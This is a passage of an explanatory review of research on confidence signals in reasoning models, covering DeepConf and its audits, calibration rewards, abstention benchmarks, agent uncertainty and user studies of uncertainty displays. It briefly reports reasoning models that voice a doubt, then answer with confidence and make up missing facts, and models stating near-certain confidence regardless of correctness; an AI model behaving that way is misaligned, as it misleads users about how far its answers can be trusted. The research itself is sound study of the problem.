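The answer 204 wins by three to two when votes count equally, and by 46.2 to 36.2 when they are weighted by confidence. But if the software keeps only the two most confident chains, 210 wins. Weighting alone would overturn a three-to-two vote only if the minority's average confidence were more than 1.5 times the majority's, so filtering matters much more than weighting.

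To save tokens, DeepConf first runs 16 warm-up chains to the end for each problem and records each chain's lowest window confidence. In the strict setting, the threshold is the score that only the top 10% of these chains reach. DeepConf stops any later chain as soon as its current window's confidence falls below the threshold. It also stops sampling new chains once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

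### What DeepConf gained and lost

The team tested five open models on four maths competitions, and three of the models also on graduate-level science questions. These are the average accuracies with 512 chains over all 23 combinations:

| Part of the chain used for the score | Weighted vote of all chains | Weighted vote of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| Whole chain (self-certainty) | 83.0% | 83.9% |
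| Lowest window | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Final window | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Plain majority voting also scored 83.0%. As in the five-chain example, weighting alone made almost no difference. Strict filtering gained about 1.5 points on average, and self-certainty without a sliding window accounted for more than half of that gain.

Token confidence in the first tenth of a chain did not help predict whether the chain would succeed. Fu and colleagues attribute this to chains beginning with setup and planning. Yet *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on a model's activations can predict success from the first few tokens, even when the researchers control for difficulty. The activations may therefore contain early information that token confidence does not capture.

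The average gain of 1.5 points conceals large differences:

| Model and competition | Plain majority | Top 10% by final window |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 75.7% |

The 99.9% is the paper's headline result, but each of these competitions has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained about one problem on AIME and lost slightly more than one on HMMT. Each figure averages 64 random draws from a pool of 4,096 chains, which removes most of the random variation from sampling chains but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

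Strict filtering by each chain's least confident window helped in 12 of 20 combinations of model and maths competition and hurt in the other eight. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident chains agree on a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% of chains was safer but gained only 0.17 points on average.

The token savings look more impressive. The largest came on AIME 2025, where the strict setting cut GPT-OSS-120B's usage by 84.7%, from 323 million tokens to 49 million, while accuracy rose slightly, from 97.1% to 97.9%. Other savings in the strict setting ranged from 44% to 81%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same competition fell from 82.5% to 78.1%.

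Much of the reduction in tokens comes from ending the vote early, which doesn't require a confidence score. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence chains reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and also ending the vote at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million. The baseline always ran all 512 chains. A fairer baseline would be plain voting that also stops when the chains agree.

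### The chain-length audit

Shorter chains tend to be correct more often, perhaps because a model writes more when it has trouble with a problem. A score that only tracked length would therefore seem to detect errors. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether DeepConf's lowest-window score does more than track length.

The audit uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or 8,000 chains in total. The main measure is AUROC among chains for the same problem. It includes only problems with both correct and incorrect finished chains, which leaves 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K.

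To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a chain's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other chains for the same problem, and then ranked the chains by what the line didn't explain. These are the AUROCs:

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

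Length was clearly better than confidence on MATH500 and about equal on GSM8K. With length removed, the confidence score was no better than guessing on either set. The 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.58 on GSM8K and 0.37 to 0.61 on MATH500, which is wide enough that a modest effect could remain on MATH500.

A longer reasoning chain has more windows, so its lowest window confidence tends to be lower. Similarly, the coldest week in a ten-year weather record is likely to be colder than the coldest week in a one-year record, even if the climate hasn't changed.

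Averaging would nearly eliminate this effect if each token's confidence varied independently of its neighbours. The average of 2,048 independent values has a standard deviation about 45 times smaller (the square root of 2,048) than a single value, so even the lowest window would be close to the overall average. But token confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low over long stretches, and the sliding window preserves these drifts.

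Mallappa confirmed this within single chains, where differences between good and bad chains can't affect the result. As the software read from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens into a MATH500 chain, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the confidence values, which removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial signal that had the same pattern of slow and fast variation but was otherwise random, the fall was 1.10, so that pattern is enough to explain the whole effect.

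The audit also bears on Fu and colleagues' claim that drops in confidence at words such as "wait" disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at these words, by 1.3 standard deviations on MATH500, and recovers over about 50 tokens. But the dip has the same shape in correct and incorrect chains, and incorrect chains contain only slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8. A single dip is also too short to affect DeepConf much. Even if it stayed at full depth for 50 tokens, it would lower a 2,048-token average by only 0.03 standard deviations.

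Filtering chains by confidence didn't reliably improve voting accuracy. MATH500 left little room for improvement, because plain voting got 92.0% of the problems right and only 92.5% had any correct chain. GSM8K is a better test, since voting got 91.0% right and 98.0% of the problems had a correct chain, but no confidence score gave a consistent gain there either.

Stopping chains early did no better than sampling fewer chains. On MATH500, at half the full compute, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%, a difference of about three problems. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at moderate compute.

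These results don't show that DeepConf fails in the setting it was designed for. The audit covers one small model, and keeping the top 10% of 16 chains leaves one or two chains to vote, compared with about 51 of 512. A limit of 8,192 tokens also cut off 17.7% of the MATH500 chains. Of the chains that finished, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than a single window, so their lowest-window score was just the average over the whole chain. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B's chains on AIME 2025 averaged about 21,000 tokens.

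The explanation about minimums also doesn't apply to the final window, which is always the same size and produced the 99.9%. In the audit, length matched or beat every confidence score tested, including the final-window score, but the cause must be different for that score.

### Tests on larger models

The best independent evidence on larger models comes from Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They compared several scores on five reasoning models, again among chains for the same problem. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on the 2026 HMMT competition and on a set of olympiad-level science problems:

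| Score | GPT-OSS-120B, maths | GPT-OSS-120B, science | Ministral 14B, maths | Ministral 14B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's final window | 0.728 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.349 |
| Self-certainty | 0.664 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| P(True) | 0.550 | 0.568 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| Prefix consistency | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.712 | 0.652 |

DeepConf's score was useful for GPT-OSS-120B on maths but weak on science. On Ministral it was worse than guessing, as wrong chains usually ended with higher confidence than correct ones. One possible cause is that failed chains sometimes end in repetitive text, which is very predictable. Filtering Ministral's chains by confidence would therefore tend to discard the correct ones. P(True), the best score in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests on ordinary chat models, performed about as well as guessing for both reasoning models.

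The last row shows the researchers' own method, which cuts each chain three quarters of the way through, has the model write the rest again, and gives more weight to answers that come up both times. On the maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer 87.8% of the time when that answer was right and 48.1% of the time when it was wrong. Across all models and benchmarks, the method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to get nearly all of voting's benefit, even counting the rewritten text. It needs no token probabilities, but it would favour a wrong answer that the model reaches every time.

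Other tests of DeepConf give mixed results:

- *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes a rival method that beat plain voting by 5.4% on average and DeepConf's strict final-window filter by 1.7%. DeepConf itself must therefore have beaten plain voting by nearly 4%.
- With 128 chains, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf's scores barely changed the vote unless the filter kept only the top 10%. That filter did worse than in the original tests, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of chains.
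- *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to a model that carries out tasks on websites. The success rate was 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.
- Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tried it on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. With eight chains on GSM8K, DeepConf scored 33.4% and plain voting 31.6%, but plain voting reached 41.3% just from a lower sampling temperature.

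Token confidence probably contains some information about which chains are right, at least for some models on competition maths. It is much less clear whether it adds anything to what chain length already shows. Fu and colleagues compared DeepConf with plain voting, not with selection by length, and Iwase and colleagues didn't include length among the scores in their main comparison either. Ranking Fu and colleagues' 4,096 chains per problem by length and repeating the vote would settle the question for the larger models. Until someone does this, a developer who wants to save tokens has good reason to try sampling fewer chains and stopping when they agree before adding a confidence filter.

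## Experiments that let confidence change the next reasoning step

A confidence score might change what a model writes within a reasoning chain if an outside program reads the score and steps in when it is low. Developers could also put the score into the text the model reads, or train the model to state its confidence honestly. Choosing between chains or stopping them early doesn't change what the model writes within a chain.

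### Reasoning only before uncertain lines of code

Writing out a chain of thought can make a model's answer worse. In *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that finds the smallest number of products costing exactly *n* dollars. The model wrote a correct program directly, but when it planned first, it used a faulty shortcut. Their method, UnCert-CoT, has the model reason only where it is uncertain.

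The software checks the model at the start of each new line, because earlier work found that code is hardest to predict there. It looks at the first token after the indentation and computes one of two measures:

entropy measure = entropy / log(size of the vocabulary)

gap measure = 1 − (probability of the top token − probability of the second token)

Both run from 0 to 1. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the gap measure is 0.95, and if they have 0.90 and 0.05, it is 0.15. When the measure used is below a threshold, the model writes the line directly. When it is above the threshold, the model samples five short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate line, and the software keeps the line whose tokens have the widest average gap between the top two probabilities.

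These are the shares of problems that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved:

| Method | HumanEval (164 problems) | MHPP (210 harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code directly | 48.1% | 23.3% |
| Always reason first | 40.8% | 16.2% |
| Always plan first | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| UnCert-CoT, entropy measure | 55.5% | 26.2% |
| UnCert-CoT, gap measure | 56.1% | 25.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 6.1% on MHPP is relative and is calculated from a second table, which lists the direct method at 24.7%. The new method solved three or six more problems out of 210, depending on which baseline is right. On HumanEval, it solved 13 more problems than the direct method but only three more than planning first. With a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the gain on HumanEval was one problem.

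Being selective seems to matter, because the method did worse than writing the code directly when the threshold was below 0.1, which triggers reasoning much more often. But Zhu and colleagues didn't compare it with reasoning before the same number of randomly chosen lines, so it is unclear how much the confidence score contributes. Part of the gain comes from choosing among five candidates. With a single piece of reasoning at each uncertain line, the model solved 22.9% or 24.3% of MHPP, about the same as without reasoning.

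### Looking something up when confidence drops

More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Two methods from 2023 therefore respond to low confidence by searching for information.

FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues describe in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, has the model draft its next sentence. If any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, FLARE uses the draft as a search query, adds the retrieved documents to the prompt and has the model write the sentence again. On four tasks that require long, factual answers, FLARE did as well as or better than the other retrieval methods they tested.

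In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues check only the key concepts in each sentence, such as names and dates. When the token probabilities for a concept are low, the model writes a question about it and answers the question using a web search. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model repairs the sentence before writing the next one. This reduced GPT-3.5's average hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. Early repair helps because a false sentence left in the text can lead to more false sentences.

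Both methods rely on token probabilities, so they won't trigger a search when the model repeats a misconception with high confidence. Checking just the names and dates does avoid some needless searches where only the wording is uncertain.

### Doubt written into the text

None of these methods include the confidence score in the model's input. Software could instead insert a remark such as "confidence in the last step: 40%" into the reasoning chain and leave the response to the model.

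A fair test would need at least three versions of the same reasoning chains, one with the real confidence score, one with a random score and one with no score. Any remark about confidence might prompt the model to check its work, whether or not the number is accurate. If the random score helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from the reminder to check.

Doubts that models write without being prompted to provide indirect evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or at least point out that it is missing.

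A second language model found more expressions of uncertainty when it judged the reasoning chains along with the final answers than when it judged the answers alone. The reasoning models still gave definite answers, and often made up the missing information. Including the chains also produced more false alarms on answerable questions, particularly for s1, a model designed to write "Wait" often, so some of the written doubt may have been a habit of style. But the results show that a model can write down a relevant doubt and then answer as if it had not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

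Models did change their answers when Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when to decline. The models declined more of the unanswerable questions without declining many more answerable ones. A written score might therefore work better with a rule attached, such as an instruction to recheck any step scored below 50%.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess can then only help, and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misjudged confidence:

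reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
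| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For an answer with a chance *p* of being right and a stated confidence *q*, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². When *q* equals *p*, the second term is zero and the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Maximizing the reward therefore doesn't require sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

The penalty alone wouldn't have this property. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 and incur no penalty, while an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would lose 0.24 on average. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this, because the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.36. The fix fails with some penalties, such as a logarithmic one, where the honest answer would average 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0.

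The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the team had removed none, one or both of the two that it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a confidence score. These are the results on HotpotQA and, averaged, on six other sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions:

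| Training and score | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Standard reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
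| Standard reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the standard reward apparently gave every answer a confidence score near 100%. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of its answers that were wrong, and its AUROC is no better than chance. Training with the calibration reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy.

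The calibration error of 0.03 is not very impressive, because a model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would do at least as well. Its average squared error would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model's stated confidence adds only modest information about which answers are wrong. Token probabilities ranked answers slightly better on HotpotQA and required no special training. The trained confidence was clearly better on the other question sets, which is the more useful result because people rarely ask only the kind of question a model was trained on.

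Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration error on the other sets is still high. When they sampled several answers to the same question, the confidence scores for different answers often added up to more than 100%. A model might give one city 80% in one sample and another city 70% in the next, although at most one can be right.

They also trained models on maths problems. One version, which was first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, had the lowest calibration error outside maths, 0.18. But its accuracy there was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the standard reward. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model lose some of what it had learned.

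The confidence score helped in choosing between reasoning chains, since a vote weighted by confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote. These results do not show that honest confidence improves reasoning within a chain, because the model states its confidence after its answer, when it is too late to change the answer.

Writing out the analysis improved the calibration of the confidence score. Without the analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But asking the model trained with the standard reward to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

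### What ordinary reasoning training does to abstention

Damani et al. cite 2025 work by Yoon et al. and Mei et al., which found that reasoning models can improve their calibration by thinking slowly and examining their own reasoning. Mei et al. also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident.

The results in AbstentionBench were less favourable. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions were worse at declining unanswerable questions on every dataset, with an average drop of 24%. They were worse even on maths and science questions from which the team had deleted necessary information, although reasoning models do especially well in those subjects.

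When the team raised s1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The team also tested published versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from each stage of its training. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

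Both findings can be true because calibration tests mostly use questions that have answers. For the question about the dog, the model might assume that the dog weighs 10 kg and conclude that the dose is 50 mg. The arithmetic is right, so high confidence in that step is justified. The mistake is assuming the weight, and more reasoning gives the model more opportunities to make such assumptions.

The benchmark's judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have changed their training methods since then, so the size of the drop may be quite different for the leading models of late 2026. The incentive behind the drop remains wherever training rewards only correct answers, because declining to answer is never rewarded more than guessing.

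### Whether reasoning works outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chains of thought fail whenever a problem differs from the training data. If they are right, a distribution check on reasoning would be valuable. The researchers trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

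The puzzles combine two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The model writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought and the final string as its answer.

The models got 100% of the puzzles exactly right on combinations from the training data. When the training data included three of the four possible pairs of operations and the test used the fourth, they got 0.01% exactly right. They also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training, often adding or dropping letters to match the training length.

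Replacing the letters twice should turn APPLE into NCCYR and back into APPLE. Models that had never seen this pair of operations followed the most similar pair they knew, so they wrote NCCYR correctly and then moved a letter instead of replacing all five. In another test, models trained on one order of the two operations got the right final answer every time for the reverse order, but with the wrong intermediate string. The order doesn't affect the result, so they could reach the right answer by following the familiar steps.

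In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is far too small to support conclusions about real reasoning models. He also points out that the puzzles need no natural language and offer no choice between approaches, so a model can't notice a mistake and try something else. He adds that people also reason badly outside their own field, and that the paper he criticizes doesn't compare the models with people.

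The revised paper partly answers the point about size. It includes models with up to 3 billion parameters, as well as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the puzzles, and reports similar trends for all of them. But fine-tuning a large model on a few narrow patterns is likely to make it follow those patterns, so the fine-tuned results don't show how it would reason without the fine-tuning. The models also learned the missing combination quickly when it made up about 1.5 in 10,000 training examples. A web-scale corpus probably contains at least a few examples of most simple combinations.

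Zhao and colleagues also prove that the error on new problems is at most the training error plus terms for sample size and for the distance between the two distributions. If the new problems have no overlap with the training data, this upper limit exceeds the largest possible error, so the theorem is consistent with both complete success and complete failure.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on problems of at most four steps also solved longer ones, in tests with up to 11 steps. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) explain how this can work. A model that has learned every kind of step a new problem needs can solve it by applying those steps one after another, even if it has never seen the whole sequence. They prove that the error on the whole problem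 is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps. The constant depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps.

In a simpler version of the same idea, if each of ten steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the whole chain goes wrong at most 10% of the time. That limit is the sum of the steps' error rates, so it grows with the length of the chain, and long problems remain harder.

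Their experiments used symbolic puzzles and word problems from GSM8K. The models generalised to longer and new combinations, but writing down the current state of the problem at each step was crucial. This may explain the conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results. In Zhao and colleagues' puzzles, moving a letter was a familiar operation, but doing it at that point in that combination was not, so the step as a whole may have been outside the training distribution.

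### Whether a distribution check could work on one step

Liang, Yuan and Zhou also consider steps that differ from those in training. For each step, their bound then adds a term that measures how much a model's average error can differ between the training steps and the steps the new problem needs. In principle, software could estimate this term for each kind of step and have the model recheck the riskiest ones. But nobody can calculate it for a single sentence in a chatbot's chain, because it compares whole distributions of steps, and estimating it would require knowing both the training steps and the right answers.

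Checking whether a step looks typical of the training data would be more practical, but it would miss the wrong steps in the letter puzzles because they were typical too. When a model moved a letter instead of replacing all five, it repeated something it had done many times in training. Only a check that also used the instructions could catch the error.

Typical steps can also be worse than unusual ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compares human-written solutions with chains generated by language models, using the loss at the start of training to measure how far each is from the model's own distribution. The human solutions were further away than completely flawed generated chains, so a check based on this distance would tend to flag the human solutions and accept the flawed chains.

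*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) instead proposes looking for errors directly, with a detector that searches the model's hidden states for the first wrong step of a chain. The method trains one scoring system on steps labelled as right or wrong, then trains a second to reproduce the scores from hidden states alone. Once trained, the detector needs no labels or extra samples. It is a kind of probe, so like other probes it could have difficulty with tasks unlike those it was trained on.

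### Confidence over a long series of actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An early mistake can affect every later step, so a confidence score for the final answer may come too late to be useful.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to tell how likely the whole run is to succeed, because that also depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is 95% confident in each, and each step is in fact right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right in about 60% of runs (0.95^10). If errors always occur together, so that a run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the figure is 95%.

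Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and derive an upper limit on the gap that depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. They then tested four models on real tasks with up to 50 steps and found that step errors within a run were correlated. Multiplying the confidence scores, as one would for independent steps, can therefore give a misleading estimate.

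They also asked whether an agent's stated confidence helps predict success while the task is still under way, but it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Chain length poses the same problem for DeepConf.

Averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent always states 70% confidence, but its true chance of success is 80% at early checkpoints and 60% at late ones. With equal numbers of early and late checkpoints, the average chance of success is 70%, so the agent appears perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues found this late overconfidence in their data and recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in a run.

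Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model. A search engine may return an outdated page, or a website may change while the agent is using it. Measures of the model's confidence can't fully account for these problems because they depend on things the model hasn't observed.

An agent can't decide what to do next from an estimate of the risk alone, even an accurate one. If a booking site is down, for example, the booking is unlikely to succeed whether or not the agent rechecks its plan. But a short pause could save the whole task if the agent is about to pay for a flight on the wrong date. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is how much stepping in now would improve the outcome. To measure that, researchers would have to step in on some runs, let comparable ones continue, and compare the results.

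## Experiments with people who see a confidence signal

A confidence score should help readers accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Lowering readers' trust in the model isn't enough, because a reader who rejects everything also loses the right answers.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, turn this into a number. People answer a question alone, see a model's advice and then answer again. The researchers keep only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, since the others don't show whether anyone relied on it. They then compute

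appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice adopted / share of bad advice adopted

If readers adopt 70% of the good advice and 50% of the bad, the ratio of the two shares is 1.4. A warning that lowers the shares to 56% and 40% prevents some mistakes and causes others, but leaves the ratio at 1.4. A warning that lowered only the share of bad advice, to 35%, would raise the ratio to 2.

### A score for the answer, for each step or for each word

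A display can give one uncertainty score for the whole answer, score each step of its reasoning, or shade individual words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared all three. The 192 participants lived in the US and did not work in medicine, and most had degrees. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. A quarter saw no uncertainty display, and the rest saw one of the three. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

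A red bar showed the model's uncertainty about its whole answer, which the model had stated as a percentage. A diagram of the steps connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

The word display was a heatmap made from token log-probabilities. The software drops punctuation, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word, and converts the result:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log-probability)

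A one-token word with a log-probability of −0.69 got an uncertainty of 0.50. More uncertain words had a darker red background. Readers could hover over a word to see its exact value, or set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stood out.

These are the estimated results:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
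| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scored steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People who saw a heatmap of shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty. No other display changed agreement significantly. The heatmap raised acceptance by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so it didn't make people more accurate. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant.

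Surprisingly, pointing out doubtful words increased agreement. The researchers suggest that word-level cues reassure readers about individual words. Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so they stay pale, and a reader may assume that the pale words are fine. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The diagram of scored steps didn't change agreement, but people who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, and they followed fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people treated the diagram as a check in itself and saw less need for an outside source. The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, while the single score lowered it to 4.09.

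The effect on people's confidence in the model is less clear. The main analysis found no difference between the displays. In a later exploratory analysis, confidence was lowest among people who saw no uncertainty information and highest among those who saw the diagram. The two analyses give different averages for the same groups, so neither is strong evidence.

The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities and the other scores from the model's stated confidence, and one display was a diagram of arguments while another used a red bar. The researchers reply that each level requires its own method in practice. That's fair, but the study therefore compares three designs, and the effect of the level of detail alone remains unknown.

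### Fewer things to check in a long answer

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *U-Lens* that showing people uncertainty doesn't help them manage it. Their tool, also called U-Lens, marks doubtful words, sentences, longer passages and connections between statements, then lists them in order of priority. Clicking a mark opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

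Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed one long answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The same small classifier produced the support labels and most of the priority scores. The open model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, which were biographies or explanations of historical events or scientific concepts. Participants imagined they were preparing the text for a teammate and could check only five items.

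| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements of the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand, 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. With only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement there.

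Participants also often failed to recognise errors in the items they checked, a problem that better marking wouldn't solve. With U-Lens, about 97% of the checked items contained an error, but people judged only 72.5% of them correctly. They would have done better by calling every item wrong without checking. This may be partly because they could consult only one Wikipedia page and two language models, which were probably not enough to settle some items.

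None of these measures counts the errors left in the text. Thirteen participants said the tool drew their attention to details they would have assumed were correct, but six worried about reading in fragments or overlooking unmarked text. One said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". U-Lens added finer marks, a ranking, explanations and advice at once, so the study can't show which of them saved the time.

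### The same paragraph marked by word and by claim

An invented example shows why the unit of marking matters. Suppose a model writes this about a biologist who was actually born in Porto:

> Elena Marsh, a noted marine biologist, was born in Lisbon in 1931. She joined the Harwick Institute in 1958 and published her first book three years later.

These are the scores that Villavicencio and colleagues' formula would give to some of the words, with invented token probabilities:

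| Word | Token probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| noted | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lisbon | 0.40 and 0.99 | 0.37 |
| joined | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1958 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.21 |
| published | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.5, and all the other words below it, the reader sees this:

> Elena Marsh, a **noted** marine biologist, was born in Lisbon in 1931. She **joined** the Harwick Institute in 1958 and **published** her first book three years later.

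All three marks are on choices of wording. The model could have written "leading" for "noted" or "moved to" for "joined" without changing any important fact. The only error, "Lisbon", is unmarked. The second half of the word was nearly certain once the model had written the first half, so averaging the two made the word's uncertainty too low for it to be marked. Multiplying the probabilities instead would raise its uncertainty to 0.60 and mark it, but the other three marks would remain.

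To mark claims, the software could have the model write ten more biographies and count how many repeat each claim. Suppose four of them say Lisbon and five say Porto, while at least nine agree with every other claim. The reader then sees one mark:

Elena Marsh, a noted marine biologist, was born in Lisbon in 1931. She joined the Harwick Institute in 1958 and published her first book three years later.

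A note beside the mark could mention Porto, so the reader would know what to look up. With only a single score of 85% for the whole paragraph, the reader would not know which sentence to check.

Claims are harder to mark than words, though. The software has to decide where each claim begins and ends, and it can't check "three years later" without the date before it. The extra biographies also take time and money. If Lisbon appeared in all ten, the claim display would leave the error unmarked, which might make a careful reader less likely to check it.

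### Warnings, hidden answers and hedges

A general warning is much cheaper than any of these displays. Bo and colleagues compared one with word highlighting in an experiment with 400 recruits. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars. GPT-4o then gave advice in one of four forms:

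- Some people saw the plain advice.
- Others saw the same advice with a sentence at the end asking them to verify it.
- A third group saw uncertain tokens highlighted, in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was below about 61%.
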